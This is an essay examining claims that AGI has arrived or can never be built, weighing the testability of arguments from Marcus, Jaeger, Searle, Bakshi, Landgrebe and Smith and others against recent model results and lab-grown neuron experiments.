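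Gary Marcus and two colleagues also replied in Nature. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus writes that claims like this one mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility.

The next round, in September, involved less argument. After OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had said much the same in March. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), he then defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but left out that benchmark in September.

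Greg Brockman was vaguer about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're into the AGI era now" and that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next one. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but said it hadn't turned out that way.

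Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He preferred a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up for a bet. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and the two men agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. A report by the consultancy Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had also helped develop a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult. Forrester has a point, because very few well-educated adults could write a screenplay of that calibre.

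Forrester bases its own verdict, that AGI is here but barely competent, on criteria it published in August 2025. It was right to publish them in advance. But to qualify for the lowest grade of AGI, a system only has to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which doesn't seem to require generality.

The AGI Society tried to be more systematic by comparing Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed. It found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had measured some of the proposed abilities in Astra. Even the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that Astra did very well on, warn that a top score does not prove AGI. The society also pointed out that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a stronger internal model. Astra only formalised and checked it. A company's systems can together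 do everything an AGI should do even if no single system does.

The economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that we "absolutely have not achieved AGI", would look for signs of it in real interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise those rates by about a point. This test doesn't require anyone to agree on what intelligence is. But it measures how much growth investors expect, and a machine could be generally intelligent for some time before those expectations changed.

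According to Watkins, Popper held that an observation can refute a theory only if different people can check it. "Astra is generally intelligent" is not yet such an observation, which is why the dispute got nowhere. Two people can agree about everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether it refutes the critics, because they never agreed on what would count as a refutation.

### Whether "more scale will suffice" is any easier to test

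Some claims made by defenders of AI are as hard to test as those of the critics, though defenders like to present untestability as the critics' problem. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said of the debate over how far text models could go that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The usual claim is that present methods will produce AGI with enough computing power and data, with no upper limit on how much might be needed. An AGI built this way would prove the claim, but no disappointing model can refute it, because the next one might be large enough.

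Watkins describes a man searching for the cure for a disease. If he gives up after years of disappointment, he has in effect refuted the hypothesis that, say, three years of hard research would find one. His belief in a cure becomes an article of faith if he never gives up, though Watkins adds that this sort of pig-headedness is sometimes good for science. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that investors had spent roughly half a trillion dollars on scaling and that it had failed to produce AGI. This would have refuted a prediction that half a trillion dollars was enough. It is only a discouraging result for the open-ended claim that scaling will eventually produce AGI, because a defender can reply that it will take a trillion.

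*The Relativity of AGI* argues that predictions of a sudden leap to generality through scaling are not well-formed until someone explains what "general" means. The same is true of predictions that no such leap will happen.

"Scale" can also become as loose as F. Companies change their methods as they enlarge their models, so it is rarely clear what scale alone achieved. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system keeps its memories in the network or in written notes, and whether it is a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or something else. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working product, but if a new kind of network with a new kind of memory would also count as a success for scaling, the claim that scaling will lead to AGI amounts to the claim that someone will build AGI by some method.

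The critic's claim is easier to refute than the defender's. If scaling up present methods produced a system both sides agreed was AGI, that would prove the defender right and the critic wrong. Only a proof that F exists could prove the critic right and the defender wrong. By Popper's standard, the critic's claim is the more scientific of the two because it runs the greater risk of being refuted, but only if the critic is willing to say beforehand what would refute it.

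### What a testable version would need

Watkins's examples suggest that both claims can be repaired by making them more specific and setting limits. A critic should name F and explain how to check whether a system has it without looking at whether the system succeeds. This doesn't require a full theory of F. Nutrition researchers could test for vitamins before isolating any, by changing what animals ate. The critic should also settle on a definition of AGI, predict a particular task at which systems without F will fail, and give a date.

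One testable prediction is that before the end of 2030, no AI system whose network stays fixed after training will run an online shop at a profit for a year without human help. Engineers can check whether the network changed and an accountant can check the profit, so nobody has to decide whether the system is intelligent. One success would refute the prediction. Repeated failures would support it only weakly, because the fixed network might not be what caused them. The support would be much stronger if similar systems that did update their networks succeeded.

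A deadline matters more to defenders of scaling than to critics, because the claim that scaling will produce artificial general intelligence can't be refuted until it has a deadline or a budget. The claim that no system of this kind will ever achieve it is already refutable, and a deadline would only set when the critic could claim to be right.

A fixed definition is useful even to people who dislike it, because it lets them track change. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% (Fortune, 2026). The Marcus–Brundage list is also useful because it sets specific tasks and a pass mark. But neither specifies an F, so a poor result on either would show that a system had not yet reached AGI without showing that it lacked anything biological.

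Šprogar does name requirements, and his testbed, AGITB, is a serious attempt to make a claim of this kind testable. A system receives a stream of ten-bit patterns and has to predict the next one, learning as it goes. Among other things, it has to start with no knowledge of its world, recognise a familiar sequence when one bit is wrong, and apply a rule it has learned to a pattern it has never seen. It must pass all twelve tests, most of them 5,000 times without failure.

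Šprogar presents his twelve requirements as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, so a general intelligence that failed to meet one of them would refute his hypothesis. He says instead that the hypothesis would be refuted if a plainly unintelligent system met all twelve. But such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already accepts.

On some views, AGI already exists. Šprogar writes that large language models violate the assumption behind the uninformed start because they are already trained. If Chen and colleagues are right that these models are generally intelligent, starting uninformed is not a requirement for AGI. Checking whether the models are generally intelligent is a much better test of Šprogar's hypothesis than the one he proposes, but it depends on a definition of AGI, and he doubts people will ever agree on one.

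Some of the other requirements look doubtful even without a machine to test them. One is that every input leaves a permanent trace. Šprogar treats this as an idealisation, conceding that no system with a fixed amount of memory can satisfy it exactly. A strict reading would therefore probably exclude people. Another requirement, based on the fact that a neuron can't fire again immediately after firing, is that a system must be unable to learn any sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row. A machine that could learn those sequences as well as all the others would fail because of that extra ability.

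Šprogar also tried to beat his own tests. He built a learner from generic parts, tuned it against the failures he saw, and got it to pass all twelve, although he says it is "not intelligent in any meaningful sense". He concludes that this exposes a weakness in the testbed and leaves the hypothesis intact, because a system can pass the tests without meeting the requirements behind them. He is right, since a designer can build in the rule that a system is supposed to learn, and no test can detect knowledge that every fresh copy shares. But the same reasoning lets him explain away a pass by any system whose designer had seen the tests, which are public.

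## Arguments that name the biological requirement

Some critics name the requirement they say machines lack, such as the way organisms make themselves, a body that needs looking after, know-how that nobody can put into words, or consciousness. Naming it lets other people check whether machines lack it and whether intelligence requires it.

### Self-manufacture and goals of one's own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that true AGI is extremely unlikely without autopoiesis, the biologists' term for how a living cell constantly manufactures itself. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into the enzymes and membranes that keep the metabolism running.

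Jaeger argues that a general intelligence has to set its own goals. To do that, a system must act on its own behalf, which it can only do if it has to keep making itself in order to go on existing. Even a bacterium meets this condition, and it swims towards food without anyone having given it the goal of staying alive. A program gets its goals from the people who wrote it, trained it or use it. Jaeger therefore expects programs to beat people at many well-defined tasks, such as chess and long mathematical proofs, but not at choosing goals, using common sense or working out what the problem is. In July 2026 he was still presenting the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

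Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes goal-setting, but a definition of AGI based on performance need not. An accountant can be excellent at her job even if her boss sets all her targets. Jaeger could answer that the accountant, unlike a program, is free to resign, but that freedom is not what makes her good at accounting.

The step from goals to self-manufacture is harder to defend. Organisms didn't choose the goal of staying alive either, since they acquired it through evolution. Jaeger answers that an organism's goal arises from its own organisation, whereas a program's comes from outside. That difference is real, but a bacterium has the right kind of goal and very little intelligence, and Jaeger doesn't show why a goal's origin should affect how well a system pursues it.

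Jaeger has a separate argument about relevance. To solve a problem by searching through options, a program needs a defined set of options. Deciding what belongs in that set is another problem, which needs its own set, and so on without end. He concludes that no algorithm can determine what is relevant. But he also says that bacteria do this, using evolved mechanisms for telling food from poison. A bacterium avoids the regress because it reacts without deliberating about what to consider. A trained network could avoid it in the same way, unless only living things can have such mechanisms, which is the point in dispute.

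He grants that programs can imitate self-manufacture, and that researchers have known for decades how to make patterns on a simulated grid that produce themselves. He thinks such a simulation would still leave something out, and that real self-manufacture would need software that builds its own hardware. So if anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

### New uses for old objects

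In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) turn this into an argument that no algorithm can achieve AGI. They rely on the concept of an affordance, something the surroundings offer an agent, whether good or bad. For example, a step allows climbing and a locked door prevents entry. They argue that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, as people do when they stop a ceiling leak with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

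Their main example is the open-ended use of objects. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. The argument then goes like this:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it cracks coconuts.
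3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.

Therefore no algorithm can discover a truly new use.

The first premise is true, but people can't write the list of uses either. To match a person, a machine only has to find a good use when one is needed, and it can do that by reasoning from the general properties of objects. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could arrive at the idea of cracking coconuts on an engine block if it had the information that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't be a new discovery, since the answer was already implicit in that information. But a person who has the idea also knows that engine blocks are hard and coconuts break, so by this standard the person hasn't discovered anything either.

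The third premise confuses the processor with the program running on it. A processor follows fixed rules at every step, but the program doesn't have to reason deductively about engine blocks. It can guess, draw an analogy or try things at random. Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply and say that people still choose the measure of success that guides a network's training. That is true, but a measure such as success at predicting the next word isn't specifically about coconuts, and it doesn't determine in advance which ideas the trained network will produce.

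Psychologists test this kind of inventiveness by asking for creative uses of everyday objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave such a test to 256 people and several chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers equalled or beat theirs. This is only modest evidence, because the chatbots' training data probably included many odd uses of such objects, and suggesting a use is easier than carrying it out.

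Mathematics is a harder case for the critics. Like the physicist Roger Penrose, Roli and colleagues treat mathematical insight as something no algorithm has. They quote Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's conjecture as stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof without being organisms, though this doesn't settle whether they had insight.

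Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the "historicity of internal organization". A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that the phrase is an obscure name for memory, and that language models have gigabytes of it in their networks. The commenter is right that a model's training shapes what it does with an input. But Roli and colleagues mean a system's history of keeping itself in existence, which stored information doesn't provide.

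They also admit that if nobody could tell true agency from a good imitation by observation, their argument "may be of no practical importance". They reply mainly that their theory explains more about organisms than its rivals do. Even if it does, that is irrelevant to an employer choosing between a person and a program.

### A body to look after

Atilgan traces the ability to judge which problems matter to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature, energy and chemistry within safe limits. But machines such as Mars rovers also have to monitor their batteries and temperature, and they can postpone work until both are in range. A rover therefore sets priorities according to its own condition, though nobody supposes that it feels hungry.

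Better evidence comes from people with brain damage. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost the bodily signals that normally influence decisions. They could still reason logically, but the loss led them to make systematically bad decisions. This shows that human brains rely on those signals, but it doesn't show that every intelligence must.

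Bakshi also answers the objection that robots have already met the requirement. Some recent robots learn from recordings of real movements as well as from text and images. But a child handles cups before learning the word "cup", whereas these robots start from a network trained on the internet and learn to move afterwards. If the order matters, these robots should misunderstand physical situations in ways that children don't, and more practice should not correct this, which researchers could test. Bakshi concludes that a body provides some mental structures that language alone can't, but that the evidence doesn't show that a system without a body can never be generally intelligent.

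### Know-how

Denning names tacit knowledge as the requirement. *Turing's Mistake* divides it into five kinds, which *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* lists as common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. Denning calls the difficulty of encoding such knowledge the representation problem, and he expects neither older programs nor larger language models to overcome it.

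Others have made the same argument about driving. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins also argued that computers would never drive, but he thought the part that couldn't be reduced to instructions was knowledge that belongs to a community. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Nobody has written down everything a good driver knows, but neural networks could learn much of it from examples.

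Denning comes close to accepting this. He says that neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which humans won't be able to understand. If so, a machine can have know-how that nobody encoded for it, and the representation problem is no longer a reason to expect machines to lack skill. He also claims that people and machines can't understand each other's tacit knowledge. That may be a good reason to worry about controlling machines, but it doesn't show that they can't be intelligent, since two people with no common language can both be intelligent.

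Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues more cautiously that present generative AI learns from documented data, so it misses the skills and intuitions that people gain through practice and never record. Engineers could try recording more of that practice or letting the machine practice for itself.

Denning blames Alan Turing for the assumption that intelligence needs no body, but Brooks (2011) points out that in 1948 Turing called an embodied machine a "sure" route to a thinking one. Turing set that route aside because the technology of the time made it impractical. He had considered the body and bet that engineers could do without it.

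### Consciousness and the brain's causal powers

Searle's requirement, the causal powers of the brain, is the most famous and the easiest to misapply. He names it only in part, because he left it to science to find out what those powers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the broader conclusion of his argument as the claim that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

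None of this implies that a machine will fail at a task. Searle wrote in his 1980 paper that he had "no objection to the claims of weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Citing him to show that a program will never do an engineer's job misapplies his argument.

Anatoly Dneprov's "The Game", a 1961 story described in *Chinese room*, predates that thought experiment. In the story, a stadium full of people act as switches and memory cells to translate a sentence of Portuguese, a language none of them knows. The stadium translates the sentence even if nothing in it understands Portuguese.

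A critic who claims that performance requires consciousness has to name something that only a conscious system can do. Atilgan argues that the experience of pain changes behaviour and learning in ways that information processing can't copy. If so, an unconscious machine should eventually behave in ways that reveal it isn't conscious. Yet he also writes that with enough training a model's outputs become "indistinguishable" from those of thinking beings. These claims contradict each other, because if the outputs don't differ, producing them doesn't require consciousness.

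### When a simulation does the job

Critics of the idea that a computer could think argue that if a simulated fire can't burn wood, simulated thinking can't really be thinking. Ulrich sets out this reasoning in *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think* before replying to it. An article in The Conversation uses the example of a flight simulator instead. Someone who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne when they step out.

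Both observations are true, but whether they are relevant to intelligence depends on what we want from the process. We want heat from a fire and nutrients in the blood from digestion. These are physical changes, so a program that modelled every enzyme in the stomach would not nourish anyone. We want moves from a chess player. A game of chess is a sequence of moves, which people can make on a wooden board, by post or on a screen, so a program that imitates a grandmaster's moves well enough will win real games. Arithmetic is like chess in this way, which is why a simulated pocket calculator really adds.

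Defenders of the slogan can say that the computer isn't really calculating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the view Searle called weak AI makes a computer's calculation "only as-if calculation". That may be so if calculating means understanding numbers, but a tax bill worked out by the computer is the same either way.

Many activities combine the two kinds of result. The flight simulator doesn't take anyone to London, but an airliner's autopilot helps to do so, because its calculations move the control surfaces while the wings and engines supply the physical part. Similarly, a program that imitated a nurse's judgement could decide which patient to see first but would need a robot to lift one. The slogan is therefore a good objection to the claim that software will replace the wings, but not to the claim that it will replace the pilot.

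A simulation must also accurately represent whatever determines the answer, and run fast enough to be useful. A chess program that found good moves too slowly would lose on time. Chirimuuta's worry about the energy needed to copy a brain and Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model the brain mathematically both concern these requirements, and could succeed even though the slogan fails.

### Several requirements at once

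Atilgan's short paper, for example, combines these candidates. He says that thinking requires four things: bodily experience, an identity that lasts through time, self-regulation and consciousness. He says that all four belong to living nerve tissue and that software has none of them. He concludes that there are two "logically exhaustive" paths to AGI: connecting computers to living brains in both directions, or physically reproducing the brain.

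He says continuity needs a "persistent physical state that evolves through experience". A machine that kept updating its network as it worked would have one, and this kind of continual learning is an engineering problem that doesn't obviously require neurons. A robot might also supply the body. Only hormones and consciousness tie his list of requirements to biology, and he assumes rather than shows that intelligent behaviour needs them.

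Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists twenty-three requirements drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include symbol grounding (a connection between words and the things they refer to), causal reasoning, a body, taking part in a culture and its institutions, and understanding other people's incentives. Bakshi argues that no requirement on the list reduces to any other, so progress on one isn't automatically progress on the rest. Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design can produce AGI, and neither can scaling up present systems alone, but doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

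The conclusion doesn't follow, because different abilities can have a common cause. Neither swimming nor cycling reduces to the other, but a stronger heart improves both. One method of training might improve twenty-three distinct abilities, and experiments can test whether it does.

Bakshi does propose such experiments. One prediction is that progress on symbol grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would abandon it if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten model families tested within the same year. Bakshi also fairly warns that models may resemble one another because they share training data and ancestry, which limits what a correlation would prove. But if more training of the same kind raised both scores, that would count against the claim that scaling can't improve both abilities.

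Bakshi's main illustration of the thesis is a drop in test scores that a later model has reversed. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, but on the harder ARC-AGI-2, released a few months later, similar models scored between single digits and roughly 20%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. We should expect any system that is still improving to score lower on a harder test, whether or not it lacks something fundamental.

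A longer list of candidates also makes it more likely that at least one is a real requirement, but less likely that all of them are. Some look like requirements for something other than intelligence. For example, Bakshi argues that much of the law can't meaningfully apply to a system with no body to harm or confine. This might be a good reason not to let a program sign contracts, but it is irrelevant to whether the program can understand them.

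### Computing with living neurons

If living tissue supplies the missing ingredient, the direct test is to add some. Several of the critics would welcome this. Roli and colleagues suggest building robots out of biological cells, and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that neurons do more than transistors and that devices able to replicate us would need a new kind of computing. (Neurons are indeed more complicated than transistors, but a computer can use a great many transistors to imitate one neuron.)

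In 2022 Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and his colleagues described growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connecting them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, predictable signal after a hit and a burst of unpredictable noise after a miss. Within five minutes of play, the cultures were sustaining longer rallies.

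In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues used a brain organoid, a small ball of lab-grown brain tissue, to tell eight speakers apart by how they pronounced vowels. Accuracy rose from about 51% to about 78% after two days of training. Ordinary software interpreted the tissue's activity, so the tissue did only part of the computation.

These experiments show that neurons in a dish can adapt to a task, but not that they can do anything a computer can't. Ordinary programs are much better at Pong and at recognising speakers. The cells also make and maintain themselves, as Jaeger requires, so self-manufacture is not sufficient for much intelligence, though he never said it was. The Pong culture's modest play is hardly evidence against him, since the culture had no body and roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

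A better test would compare living and artificial networks of similar size and training on problems new to both. If the living networks did better, and their lead grew as both became larger, the critics would have evidence that biology contributes something. Engineers would then try to identify that contribution and copy it in software. The result would begin to support the claim that intelligence needs living tissue, rather than just benefiting from it, only if those attempts kept failing.

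## The argument that the brain cannot be modelled mathematically

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think engineers will never copy the brain's contribution in software, because nobody can produce the mathematics the software would need. They made the case in a 2022 book, and the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument the same. In October 2026 they defended it against newer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The argument goes roughly like this:

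1. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. People can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.

Therefore no computer program can be generally intelligent.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would still have no adequate model to run. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who accept that the brain is a physical system, so their argument doesn't rely on anything supernatural.

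They use "complex" in a technical sense, in contrast to what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The weather and the stock market are complex in this sense. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023) lists the book's seven marks of complexity, including chaos, where small differences at the start lead to large ones later, and a tendency for the system's parts and interactions to change over time. The 2026 paper relies mainly on another mark, non-ergodicity.

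### A bet that most players lose

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets on a fair coin toss in each round. A win multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many players, the multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays for a long time will win and lose about equally often. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

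If everyone starts with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds the average is about £13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. About one player in seven is ahead, and a few very large fortunes pull up the average.

The bet shows how an average over many cases can mislead someone who has to live through one of them. It doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are beyond mathematics, since a few lines of arithmetic describe this one. A program that watched a single player for long enough could also learn both multipliers and how often each comes up. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack this sort of regularity. But then it is the irregularity that makes those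 systems hard to model, and the bet is no evidence that brains or their surroundings are irregular in this way.

### From the bet to machine learning

Training a program means adjusting it until it makes few mistakes on a set of examples. If f is the program, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ the penalty for a mistake, training tries to reduce the average penalty over n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

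Users care about the penalty they should expect on future cases. With enough examples, the penalty on the training examples is a good guide to this if the examples and the future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of situation turn up equally often in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never holds for human intelligence or the world it deals with, so excellent training results don't guarantee future performance.

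Their earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball. No set of training data can cover every such combination.

The world does produce situations that nobody has recorded, but this doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. If half of a mint's coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, the process is non-ergodic, because tossing one coin forever gives only heads or only tails, while the average over all coins is half and half. Yet a program trained on a thousand of these coins could predict every later toss of a new coin after seeing the first. Landgrebe and Smith need the separate claim that the future will keep differing from the past in ways that matter.

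Even if it does, "no guarantee" is much weaker than "impossible". The theory gives a condition under which good results in training carry over to new cases. When the condition fails, the theory doesn't apply, and the program may do well or badly. Passing a driving test in Leeds doesn't guarantee that someone can drive in Naples, but many people who pass can. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every program must fail when circumstances change.

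Self-driving cars have since provided some evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities, has published safety analyses in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and some of the cars stalled in the road. Machines do fail in unusual situations, as Landgrebe and Smith expected, but so do people, and the cars did better overall even though nothing guaranteed their performance.

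### What computers can do in principle

Defenders of AI sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko and others proved in 1989 that a neural network with one layer of units between its input and output can match any continuous function as closely as you like over a bounded range of inputs, provided the layer is large enough. Defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from perceptions to actions, some network can reproduce it.

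Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems show only that such a network exists, not that training will find it. This is correct, so the theorems don't prove that AGI is achievable. They also object that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas people and their circumstances keep changing. That objection is weaker, because a function can take a person's history as part of its input. The same function can then give a different answer to the same question after the person has a bad day at work. The input would be enormous, so finding the function might still be hopeless in practice.

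A more ambitious defence comes from physics. The Church–Turing thesis says that a simple idealised computer, called a Turing machine, can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, since an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. Under this principle, such a computer could simulate a brain, because a brain is a finite physical system.

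Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Their better reply is that even if it is true, someone would still have to supply the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings they constantly exchange energy with, and nobody can measure all of that.

This is a good reason not to expect AGI from an atom-by-atom copy of a brain, but it also changes the claim from one about what is mathematically possible to one about what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith now say that the brain's dynamics may be computable once known, but that nobody can come to know them.

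They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one brain along one path, and would not predict what an open environment will do next. But both limits apply to a person too, and a simulation that did everything the person did would be just as intelligent by any test of performance.

### Whether a machine has to copy a brain

This argument matters only if building AGI requires a model of the brain. Rapaport identifies this as a separate premise of the book, which says the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is "to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". He distinguishes emulation from simulation. To emulate someone doing a sum, a machine has to go through the same steps, but to simulate them it only has to get the same answer. He thinks AGI needs only simulation that is good enough to fall within the wide range of human ability.

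Landgrebe and Smith use the word "model" in two senses. When they say that every algorithm implements a mathematical model, the word covers anything a computer can calculate. When they say that people can't adequately model complex systems, it means an accurate representation of something like a brain. A pocket calculator, for example, implements a model of addition without being a model of an accountant. Their conclusion follows only if a generally intelligent program has to be a model of a generally intelligent organism, which is the point in dispute.

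Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, uses hurricanes to distinguish predicting a particular system from modelling its general type. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but scientists can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Perhaps nobody can build a copy of a person that would make every choice that person would. That would be a problem for mind uploading, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Simon also mentions the SP-1200, an early drum machine that musicians made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of human drummers.

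Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, because intoxication and psychiatric illness impair thinking even when they disturb only part of the brain. These impairments, like those caused by hunger and fatigue, show what human brains rely on, but other kinds of intelligence may not need the same things.

Landgrebe and Smith's own account of steam engines also suggests that engineers can do without a complete model. They describe an engine as a complex system if you consider how energy dissipates in the boiler, but as a logic system if you consider only its main function. An engineer can regulate a locomotive's speed through the boiler pressure without predicting every movement of the steam. Intelligence might similarly depend on a manageable part of what a brain does. Nobody has shown this, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule it out for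 their argument to succeed.

### How people manage

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If so, the brain is a physical system that already does what they say no machine can do. They are materialists, so they need to explain why evolution could produce such a system and engineers can't.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers have to model what they build, whereas evolution had no plan. They also reject letting machine intelligence evolve, because they say we don't know how to engineer the drive to survive or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. But training a neural network, which doesn't require imitating natural evolution, already produces abilities that its designers couldn't have written down. They reply that a trained network is still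 an algorithm, even if it has 175 billion adjustable numbers, as GPT-3 did. That is true, but it doesn't establish what such a long algorithm can do.

Simon questions how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People don't do as well as someone with accurate models of these systems would. If muddling through with rules of thumb counts as coping, a computer can do that too.

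This seems right about weather and markets, where computer models are among the best tools people have. It is less convincing about a conversation or a playground full of children, which people handle with great skill and without an explicit model. But the fact that people are skilled at handling situations nobody can predict exactly isn't evidence that the skill can't be computed.

Simon also doubts that complexity separates brains from computers. In the Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and the resulting patterns can be so intricate that the only way to find out what happens is to run the program. A neural network changes throughout its training, and where it ends up can depend on where it started, which makes the process non-ergodic. If intelligence requires complexity, some programs may already have that complexity.

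### What "cannot" means

Rapaport's objection that "no known method works" doesn't imply "no method can work" is aimed at the third premise. The book does claim that no method could ever model a complex system adequately. It says that it means impossibility "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and gives the halting problem as an example. But the halting problem has a proof, and Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. (Other critics have tried to prove that nobody can learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible amount of time, which is a different argument.)

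The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the necessary mathematical advance, but it offers no proof. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Perhaps it would, but Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith were more careful in 2021, when they wrote that nobody could engineer such an agent "using the mathematics which exists today".

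Rapaport also accuses them of demanding perfection. The book says that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", though no human driver is that reliable. He argues that imperfect models may even be necessary for intelligence, because a mind that tried to take in every detail of the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

He is a little unfair to the book's official definition, which Simon quotes. A model is "adequate" if it meets the requirements of a particular job, and errors irrelevant to that job don't matter. But this more lenient definition makes impossibility harder to establish, since a model could be inadequate for one purpose and adequate for another. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) gives the weather forecast as an example of a merely partial imitation of a complex system. A forecast is very useful for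 planning a picnic tomorrow, though useless for planning one next month. NASA has no exact solution for the motion of many bodies under gravity, but, as Simon notes, it hit an asteroid seven million miles away and changed its course.
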